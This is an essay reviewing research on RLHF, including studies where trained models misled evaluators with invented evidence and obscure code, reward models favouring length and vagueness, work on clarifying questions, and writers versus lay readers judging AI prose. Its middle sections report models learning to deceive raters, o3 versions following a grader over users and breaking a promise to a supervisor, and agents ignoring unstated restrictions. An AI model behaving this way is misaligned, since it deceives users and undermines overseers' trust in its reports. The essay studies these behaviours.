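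However, Wu also found that swapping 30% of the labels did far more damage when the swaps fell on the closest comparisons, which is probably where lay raters make most of their mistakes about specialist answers. As the labels approached pure noise, the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39, so a reward model that learns nothing useful from its raters may still favor long answers.

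### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on trained models and real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared each of two small models, one for reading and one for programming, before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the model received a passage (about 5,000 tokens on average in the full dataset), a question and two possible answers. It had to choose an answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem (34 on average).

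For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a third. Instead, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

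Thirty-five freelancers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the reading task. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more of the reading answers, depending on the reward, and 14.3 points more of the programs. The share of answers that were correct barely rose. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators accepted many more of the wrong answers:

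| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The paper's summary gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 59% in the first row and 62% in the last.

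The detection rate therefore fell from 59% to 35% in the first reading experiment and from 70% to 52% in programming. The warfarin example assumes a fixed detection rate, which may be too optimistic. A developer who measures the rate before training could overestimate how many faults raters will notice afterwards.

The evaluators spent at least as much time checking answers after RLHF as before, but the answers had changed. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and their time on the programs rose from 540 to 558 seconds. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and the invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer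 separate functions and more complicated logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, and its mistake was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This experiment comes close to the decisive test, which would compare a reward that catches the faults with one that misses them.

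However, the experiment did not compare laypeople with experts, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study evaluators of differing ability. The programs' judges were experienced Python programmers, and the readers could have checked each answer if given an hour. Both groups lacked time. The results suggest that training can exploit any limit on checking, including a specialist's lack of time.

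*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with different measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a test set called Marketplace, empty rhetoric, unverified claims, evasive wording and misleading but true statements also became more common.

### A dispute about the set-up

Researchers who later examined Wen and colleagues' code argued that the result depends on an unrealistic set-up. During training, the reading model saw only the first 482 tokens of each story. In about 87% of the cases the critics tested, GPT-4o classified the shortened story as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the reading model's argument, not the story. The reading model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward models had no way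 to identify it, so the reading model could learn little except how to persuade.

The critics then repeated one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave the whole story to both the language model and the reward model, and had the language model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, though it had in the original experiment. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

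Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward models to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had never instructed the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for it. They still regard the deception as unintended, but they agree that where to draw that line is debatable.

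The critics' objection is strongest on what the model could see. A reward that does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones is a fair imitation of a lay person rating an answer about warfarin. But a model that has not read the story cannot answer correctly, however good the raters are, whereas a current model usually has the medical knowledge to answer the physician's request. The most informative test for expert requests would pair a model that can find the right answer with a judge who cannot check it. The repeated experiment did not test this case, because it gave the full story either to both the model and the judge or to neither.

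The 18-point increase in the programming experiment is better evidence about expert requests than the 24-point one, though its size is uncertain. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off during training, but the rest were complete, and the reward still depended on only two simple tests. The critics suspect that a limit of 384 tokens per program encouraged dense, unreadable code. They may be right, but they did not rerun this experiment.

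### Reward models that differ from their raters

The errors described so far came from the raters, and the reward model reproduced them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models can also depart from what people prefer. They tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and agreement, and vagueness.

These features occur together in ordinary answers, and a longer answer often contains more information. To vary one feature at a time, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to increase only that feature, such as its length, and then rewrite the result to reduce it. They compared these two versions, leaving out the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, and the majority of three judgements decided each pair. Four reward models and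 three automated graders judged the same kinds of pairs.

Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, showing almost no preference either way, while people chose it only 20.9% of the time. On lists, the reward models mostly agreed with people. The automated graders chose the more agreeable answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

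This experiment's result on length seems to conflict with the crowd raters' preference for long answers with major errors over short correct ones. But those long answers contained more material, while the ones in this experiment said the same thing in more words. People may like length when it adds content and dislike it when it is padding, and a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons can learn to favor length without learning that distinction. The training data of the four reward models offer some support for this kind of shortcut. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons that the researchers examined, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer used it, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list.

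A reward model can acquire such a habit from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed answers with lists from a preference dataset, then added pairs in which the two answers differed only in that the preferred one used a list. With added pairs making up 0.7% of the dataset, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. No other data contradicted the new pairs, which made the habit unusually easy to learn. Still, the one-in-six threshold applies to repeated votes on a single pair of answers, and a real reward model also applies what it has learned from other requests. A preference for polish learned from everyday questions could affect its scores for specialist ones, even if experts had labelled some of those correctly.

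The results on jargon are hard to interpret for expert requests. The judges were crowd workers rating answers to short, general questions, so it was reasonable for them to dislike technical language. A physician who asks for a differential diagnosis may want the terms those workers rejected, and a reward model that doesn't penalize jargon might serve the physician better than the crowd's judgments would.

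The more relevant results, on vagueness, come from questions about language-processing research. Three of the researchers judged the answers themselves because this took specialist knowledge. The reward models preferred broad, unspecific answers to specific ones about 61% of the time and disagreed with the researchers on more than half of the pairs. A model trained on that reward would serve someone with an exact technical question badly. However, the evidence comes from one field, and the judges had designed the test and knew what they were looking for.

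Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected the reward models by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Some of the gap therefore comes from how a reward model learns, and developers can reduce it without hiring different raters.

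### When a model follows the grader instead of the user

A model could learn particular habits that score well, such as padding or false confidence. It could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, a more general tendency that *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. In one example from the paper, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about the grader and answered 4, although the request was precise and anyone could see that the answer was wrong.

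These examples are striking, but the researchers selected them. A systematic test is difficult because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the user whenever both want the same thing. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a version of o3 on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which graders and users disagreed. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded one way of writing a Python loop and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what graders and users wanted, not how any model had behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. If both copies then wrote code in the style their graders preferred, the graders' preferences must have influenced them more than the users' did.

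The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports the results for four versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the grader more than earlier ones did when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, how much the versions favored one side over the other changed little. The shift toward the grader was clear on simple Python tasks and weaker on some of the more realistic ones.

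The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who demanded honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these roles:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
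|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of what the grader supposedly wanted grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

These were unreleased versions from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably. None of the experiments involved lay raters or specialist questions, and the grader in the documents was an automatic program that scored code. The study therefore cannot show that reinforcement learning favors laypeople over experts. A model that follows its grader would serve a physician well if the grader applied a pharmacologist's standards rather than rewarding a confident tone.

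The study adds a reason to doubt that a precise request protects the person who makes it. The physician can state ten requirements, including the dose and the guideline, but a strongly reward-seeking model would give them less weight wherever it had learned that graders reward something else. The developer would have to change what the grader rewards or train the model to depend less on the grader, because clearer wording would not solve the problem.

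## Vague requests that hide a specific intent

The assumption that AI systems serve vague requests well is plausible when the asker would be happy with many different answers. But people often write vague requests when they want something specific, and an answer that most readers would like can still be useless to them.

Suppose three people send a model the same message: "Write a short speech about my grandmother for Saturday." Ana's grandmother is turning 90. Ben's grandmother has died, and the funeral is on Saturday. Chloe has to describe a relative's life to her class at a Saturday school. The model writes a cheerful birthday toast with a few jokes. Ana is delighted, but Ben and Chloe can't use it.

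A paid rater who won't be giving the speech on Saturday compares a warm toast of a sensible length with a reply that only asks what the occasion is. To the rater, the toast looks more like finished work. If raters prefer it 70% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Suppose a model initially writes the toast and asks the question equally often. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analysed, with β at 5, training would reduce the share of replies that ask the question to 1.4%.

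Better-qualified raters would not solve this problem. A professional speechwriter could judge the toast more expertly than a crowd worker, but would not know about the funeral either. An expert could find the wrong dose of warfarin in the earlier answer, but the toast contains no error, and only the asker knows that it is the wrong speech.

### How training data records a split vote

Raters read the same request differently. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two public datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They counted a pair as disputed if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. Disputed pairs made up 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2.

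The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and identified ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair. One was unclear requests, four concerned style (length, formatting, taste and technical level), four concerned refusals, and one was errors in the answers. Unclear requests played a part in 20% of the disputed pairs from MultiPref and 22% of those from HelpSteer2. In one case, a user asked the AI to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described how robust and scalable it was, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

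These figures imply that unclear requests contributed to disputes in roughly 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. Disputes about length were about twice as common. Some of those may also come from unstated wishes, since people who want one sentence and people who want an essay often type the same question.

If a reward model captured disagreement among raters, it would give the two answers in a disputed pair similar scores. The researchers tested whether a small gap in scores identified the disputed pairs, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Conventional reward models, including two large public ones, achieved only 0.40 to 0.49. The gap was about as large when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

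One likely cause is that developers often keep only the majority's choice, so a three-to-two vote looks the same as a unanimous one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a three-to-two split should produce a reward difference of only ln(3/2), or 0.41. But training on every individual vote did not fix the problem. Reward models that predicted a range of scores for each answer were better at finding disputed pairs (0.58 to 0.65), with little or no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences.

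RLHF can teach a model to pick one reading of a vague request. If three of five raters imagine a birthday and two imagine a funeral, the reward model treats the birthday toast as the clear winner, and training makes toasts more likely. The record doesn't show that the other two raters had a different occasion in mind. A question about the occasion might have suited all five, but raters can choose it only if the model already asks such questions sometimes.

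Automated graders can add to the pressure on models to answer unclear requests without asking for clarification. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used an automated grader to score replies to such requests out of ten. Replies that answered several readings at once averaged 8.48, compared with 6.94 for replies that asked for clarification. In a separate benchmark, they found six unclear requests where one of the models had asked for clarification, and that model lost in five of them.

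*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset. Questions of any kind appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. As the researchers trained a small model on this data, its choices of when to ask questions matched those of human emotional supporters less and less. Models that other researchers trained on human preferences also asked fewer questions and gave fewer acknowledgements afterwards. All these models are several generations old, but the way they learned from preferences is still relevant.

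### Telling judges what the asker wanted

If the problem is that the rater lacks information, supplying the missing facts should change the verdict. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,881 vague requests from public datasets. Language models wrote plausible follow-up questions and answers for each request. A judge might learn, for example, that the person asking "Is coffee good for you?" has high blood pressure.

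Automated graders that saw only the request preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to GPT-4o's by 53% to 39%. When the graders were also given the extra facts, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%, although the answers were the same. Human raters' verdicts on this pair hardly changed when only the raters had the facts. They favored Gemini by 49% to 40% until the models received the facts too, and then preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. Judges who had the facts also gave style as a reason less often.

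The same researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers would suit different readers. It rated them as better suited to people with a basic understanding of the topic than to experts. A specialist who asks a vague question may therefore get an answer meant for a beginner, so the same vague request may work better for a layperson. This evidence is weak because a model supplied the ratings, and the human checks covered age, income and culture but not expertise.

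### Judging a question by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, proposed a different way to label preference data. They suspected that raters undervalue clarifying questions because raters see only one turn of the conversation. One of their examples is a question about football, which means different sports in different countries. GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning and answered.

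Their method delays the verdict until the asker has received an answer:

1. Take a question for which several people have supplied different correct answers, and treat each answer as what one simulated user wants.
2. Have the model write six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have each simulated user reply to each clarifying question according to what that user wants.
4. Have the model answer each user in the light of that reply.
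5. Score each clarifying question, and the direct answer, by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a question and the direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.
6. Train the model on the resulting preferences.

For the speech, a conventional rater would probably label the toast as better than the question "What is the occasion?" Under this method, the toast scores one third because it satisfies only Ana. The question scores 1, and so ranks higher, if the model then writes the right speech for each person.

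The researchers trained three small models and tested them on 1,960 real search queries, 1,172 of which were ambiguous. The scores below measure the overlap between the answers that the models gave and the answers that users wanted, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Answers directly | Asks, trained with a conventional reward model | Asks, trained on later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.4 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
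| Llama 3 | 24.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.4 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The new labels therefore added between 4.4 and 5.6 points to the scores of models that always ask. But asking also helped on queries with only one correct answer, where Llama 3 scored 28.2 when it answered directly and 42.9 when it asked. The simulated users knew which answer they were supposed to want, so their replies may have hinted at it. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have narrowed the possibilities. Real users usually can't give such hints because they don't know the answer.

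Deciding when to ask a clarifying question was harder than learning what to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering matched human labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The study also did not measure how human raters treat clarifying questions, so it supports the proposed remedy better than the diagnosis.

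### Recovering the intended task

A July 2026 study from Stanford tested newer models on longer conversations. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, separated finding out what a user wants from doing it. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of making decisions when some facts are hidden. Here the hidden fact is the user's task.)

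The researchers took fully specified tasks from three sources: products to buy on Amazon, professional assignments from the GDPval benchmark, and computing jobs from Terminal-Bench. A language model rewrote each task as an opening request at three levels of detail. For a toy excavator, the abstract version was "I need something to keep him busy". The concrete version described a small child who loves construction vehicles and is easily bored by quiet toys.

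The model under test talked to a simulated user for up to 15 turns and decided when it knew enough to begin. After each turn, in a separate conversation, it ranked 15 candidate tasks, one of which was the right one. The model had recovered the task if it ranked the right one first when it decided to begin. Guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. The averages for 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were:

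| Opening request | Shopping | Professional assignments | Computing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 22.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% |
| Moderate | 24.3% | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| Concrete | 27.9% | 88.0% | 78.1% |

The widely quoted range of 22% to 32% therefore applies only to the most abstract requests. For professional and computing work, a detailed request more than doubled the chance that the model understood the task, the opposite of what the original claim implies. Detail helped much less in shopping, perhaps because even the concrete requests described a need that several similar products could meet.

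Some models asked too little. GPT-5.4 started work after one or two turns on average and recovered 22% of the abstract professional assignments. Asking more did not guarantee success. The smallest Qwen3.5 model took six to nine turns and did little better, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took about four to six and recovered 40%.

To compare models with people, the researchers had 50 participants take the model's place for five products, starting from concrete requests. The participants found the right product 48% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model and about 25% for the median one. Their lead over the best model is not much larger than its margin of error, and the test covered only five products. In a more informative follow-up, the models made their choices from the participants' conversations instead of their own, and the median success rate rose to 49.5%, so the models could use good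 information but had failed to ask for it.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded a high final ranking raised the smallest Qwen model's success on abstract shopping requests from 15.2% to 23.6%. It also cut the share of cases in which the model was confident and wrong from 53% to 19%.

The absolute figures depend heavily on the set-up. The researchers told the models to ask when a request was unclear, but they turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting. The simulated users gave short replies, volunteered nothing, and sometimes had no view on a detail. Real shoppers produced similar results, but they already had a product in mind, so this check did not cover abstract requests. The test is also strict. In one professional assignment, the candidates were letters offering to buy a building, and they differed in details such as the deposit and closing date. An assistant that knew it had to draft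 such a letter could still fail the test, although in practice it could ask for those details while drafting.

### Whether agents ask before they act

Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools, such as editing files or running programs. They can do a lot of work on a wrong reading before anyone notices. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, made parts of 48 computing tasks ambiguous or removed them, then ran five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. The 20,160 runs included these conditions:

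| What the request left unclear | Finished the task | Finished and respected all restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the unclear runs in three of the harnesses, and 26.6% in the fourth. They seldom asked about restrictions. In the last row of the table, as with the toast, the work looks finished but breaks a rule the user had in mind. The zero is partly due to the test's design, which applied rules the agent had never seen. An agent could still have asked before opening data that might be private.

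No one replied to the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped. They assumed that an agent that asked a question would then do as well as one given the full request. The success rate would then rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing.

How often agents ask the user questions also varies greatly by model. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 unclear office tasks with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Claude's came 50% of the way through.

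Agents do much better when they have to ask questions first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 software projects built from real Upwork jobs, each worth at least $4,000 to the freelancer. The instructions required the agent to question a simulated client and clear up critical details before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every test in 6% of projects without asking, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, reached 67% after asking.

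The 6% probably understates how useful the software was when the agent asked no questions. The tests required specific inputs and outputs that the opening request often left out, and a real client might have accepted different ones. Real clients are also less reliable than the simulated one, which had every requirement and whose replies were checked for accuracy by a second model. Still, the rise from 6% to 49% shows that much of the failure came from missing information that the agent could obtain.

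### When a guess is better than a question

Answering questions takes time, and people often want a good default instead. Someone who asks for a packing list, for example, would rather have one than answer five questions about luggage. Yang and colleagues found that models already meet many unstated requirements, especially those about format.

The trade-off is simple to write down. Suppose the default answer suits a share s of the people who send a message. A wrong guess costs the asker r, in time spent reading, correcting and waiting, and a question costs every asker c. If the question settles the matter, asking is better on average when

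c < (1 − s)r.

If answering a question takes ten seconds and recovering from the wrong speech takes a minute, the model should ask unless more than five in six senders want a birthday toast. Among Ana, Ben and Chloe, only one in three does, so it should ask. If 95% did, it should guess. For an agent that might work for an hour on the wrong task, the same ten-second question is worth asking even if the guess is right 99% of the time.

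Asking more questions does not always help. Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up questions when talking to people in distress. The share of its replies with follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, compared with 28% for human supporters, but its agreement with the humans about when to ask improved only modestly. In software work, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as models asked more questions. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

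A model can also avoid the choice by covering several readings or stating its assumption. It could write a short toast, a short eulogy and a short school talk, or write just the toast and say that it assumed a birthday. The automated grader's preference for replies that covered several readings may be reasonable for short tasks, but it makes less sense for a large piece of software, where building three versions would take an agent much more work.

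*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found in conversation logs that assistants rarely initiated clarification and that users did most of the work of repairing misunderstandings. If a repair takes one short message, guessing first may suit users well, provided they notice when the guess is wrong. Ben will see at once that he has been given a birthday toast. But a shop owner who asks for last year's profit and receives the figure for the tax year instead of the calendar year may not notice, and may rate the answer highly.

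## Literary imitation judged by writers and by general readers

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) tested how much judgments of literary prose depend on who is judging. They gave writers and language models the same detailed brief, then had trained writers and lay readers choose between the resulting texts without knowing which were written by humans.

### One brief for writers and models

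The researchers recruited 28 writers in the United States, all but one of whom had completed or were studying for a master of fine arts (MFA) in creative writing. Five doctoral students of English literature helped choose 50 authors with distinctive styles, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, and prepare a brief for each. Each brief contained twenty excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of another passage. The task was to write that passage in the author's voice, at its original length (200 to 450 words).

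The brief for Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, specifies a narrator who buys a video recorder on September 11, 2001, loses a friend in the attacks, and later finds solace in footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower. It describes Moshfegh's characters as amoral, frank and bleakly funny.

Three writers imitated each author for $75 a passage, with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author from the same brief. This gave 150 pairs, each with one human passage and one AI passage.

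For a second comparison, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they continued its training on a narrower set of texts. They bought the books of 30 living authors from the list, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. For each author, they trained a separate copy of the model to turn the descriptions back into the passages, leaving out the passage it would later imitate. Each copy wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human imitations of that author, giving 90 pairs.

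The 28 writers also served as judges, though never of their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from the United States and Britain. Three writers and five lay judges assessed each pair, and the majority decided. The judges saw only the two passages when judging quality, but also saw the original when judging fidelity to the author's style.

### The verdicts

| Pairs in which the majority chose the AI passage | Writers | Lay judges |
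|---|---|---|
| Quality, models given the brief | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Fidelity, models given the brief | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Quality, model fine-tuned on the author | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Fidelity, model fine-tuned on the author | 81.1% | 80.0% |

When the models were given only the brief, writers preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of pairs, while lay judges preferred it in 44.0%. The lay judges' 44 to 56 split over 150 pairs could easily be chance, and on fidelity they leaned slightly towards the human passages. The paper's summary that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing is therefore too strong for this condition. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages for both quality and fidelity.

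A companion paper by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, uses the same writers and passages but 516 general readers. It also reports individual verdicts for each model, where the first paper mainly reports majorities:

| Individual verdicts for the AI passage on quality | Writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the brief | 19% | 50% |
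| GPT-4o, given the brief | 19% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the brief | 43% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's share by 39 points among writers but only 8 among general readers. It seems to have removed features that writers disliked and general readers had mostly accepted. The table also shows that writers rejected some models' prose less often than others'. They chose Claude's passages 43% of the time, which is within the margin of error of an even split.

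The papers' results differ on whether fine-tuning closed the gap between writers and general readers. The remaining difference on quality was 6.7 points and not statistically significant in the first paper, but 12 points and clearly significant in the second. With only 90 majority verdicts per group, the first paper's test could have missed a gap of either size, so the second paper is better evidence that general readers still liked the AI passages more than writers did.

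The companion paper states its main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. When judging fidelity, writers chose the fine-tuned AI passage 74% of the time, or about 2.9 times as often as the human one. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 8.16 and describes it as an eightfold preference. But the odds ratio divides the odds that the AI passage wins (2.86) by the odds that the human passage wins (0.35), which amounts to squaring 2.86.

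The fine-tuned models' win over the writers also needs some qualification. The 90 pairs contain only 30 different AI passages, so one lucky imitation counts three times. The models trained on an author's complete works, while the writers received twenty excerpts. GPT-4o also corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips in the fine-tuned models' passages before judging began. These advantages matter less when comparing the two groups of judges, because both saw the same passages.

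### What the judges were looking for

Lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well and were organised and easy to follow. They called writing "moving" or "powerful" but seldom explained what made it so. The writers gave longer reasons (126 words on average, compared with 79) and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the images, and whether a passage explained too much. Two writers independently rejected the same imitation of Annie Ernaux because its narrator kept spelling out her discomfort among rich people. Both preferred a version in which she simply admits that she did not know what yogurt was.

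In one pair, both passages imitate Tony Tulathimutte and describe a man called Kant who comes out to his family and colleagues by email. A writer preferred the fine-tuned model's version for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang. A lay judge had to reread that version and preferred the human one because its language was simple. Lay judges therefore seem to favor readable writing rather than AI writing as such. General-purpose models usually produce readable writing, while ambitious young writers often don't.

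The writers agreed with one another much more than the lay judges did. Their kappa on quality was 0.41 for the passages written from the brief and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, while the lay judges' values ranged from 0.07 to 0.22. A group can have a clear preference even when its members show little agreement, so these low values don't mean that the lay judges chose at random. If every reader independently picked the AI passage 70% of the time, two readers would agree on only 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 50% if they were guessing.

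The wording of the question may have helped the AI, because judges were told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and the first two are close to what lay judges already valued. A question about originality might have produced different answers. The judges of quality also never saw the brief, so they could not tell whether a passage covered the required content. The experiment holds a precise request constant while the judge varies, so the difference between the groups must come from the judges. But it does not measure how well the models met the request, except in fidelity of style.

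### Expert examples and expert judgements

Fine-tuning changed the writers' verdict without using their feedback. The models learned from passages by accomplished authors, not from judgments about which of the models' outputs was better. Both kinds of data come from experts, but a model learns differently from each.

Training on examples shows a model what to write, whereas judgements only rank what it has already written. Training on Kazuo Ishiguro's prose makes the model more likely to produce the words he used when it is given a description of the scene. Suppose a model avoids clichés in only one passage out of 1,000. If a writer compares 1,000 random pairs of its passages, only about two pairs will include one without clichés. The other 998 comparisons can teach the model to use better or fewer clichés, but not what prose without them looks like. Each of 1,000 passages by a good novelist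 could show it that.

Judgements have their own advantages. They can identify the model's actual faults, whereas a published novel doesn't include the drafts its author rejected. They can also cover requests that no accomplished author has answered. For example, a novelist who has never written assembly instructions could judge a model's instructions for assembling a wardrobe.

The result best fits the training-data explanation, out of the four for the gap between lay and expert requests. Each copy of GPT-4o was fine-tuned on many requests like those in the experiment, each paired with an expert's answer, and the writers' verdict reversed even though the raters were the same. But training that amplifies what raters miss could also have played a part. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's safe, polite default style to the training that came after its initial training on text. If lay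 raters had rewarded that style, fine-tuning may have undone some of the effect. Testing this would require a version of GPT-4o that had never gone through RLHF.

Across both measures, the writers gave 1,440 verdicts and the general readers gave 9,480 on the same pairs. Researchers could use this data to test expert judgements by training a copy of the same model on each group's verdicts and having both groups judge the results. The writers' set is small for this purpose, and neither paper attempted this test.

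### Whether lay taste is a mistake

A lay rater who prefers an answer with the wrong dose of warfarin has made a mistake, whatever they enjoyed about it, but preferring an easy passage to a difficult one is less clearly a mistake.

The individual verdicts allow a partial test. If general readers share the writers' taste but often miss what the writers notice, and guess in those cases, they should choose AI passages at a rate between the writers' rate and 50%.

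| | Writers chose AI | General readers chose AI | Expected if readers only missed things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, given the brief | 27% | 57% | 27–50% |
| Fidelity, given the brief | 29% | 51% | 29–50% |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 50–58% |
| Fidelity, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% | 50–74% |

On quality, the general readers fall outside the range both times, so inattention alone cannot explain their choices. Something in the AI passages attracted them more than it attracted the writers. On fidelity, their 51% for passages written from the brief is what guessing would produce. Fidelity is also closer to a question of fact, because the original is there for comparison, so it is reasonable to say that general readers missed differences that writers saw. Their verdicts on the fine-tuned passages show that they did notice a resemblance when it was strong enough.

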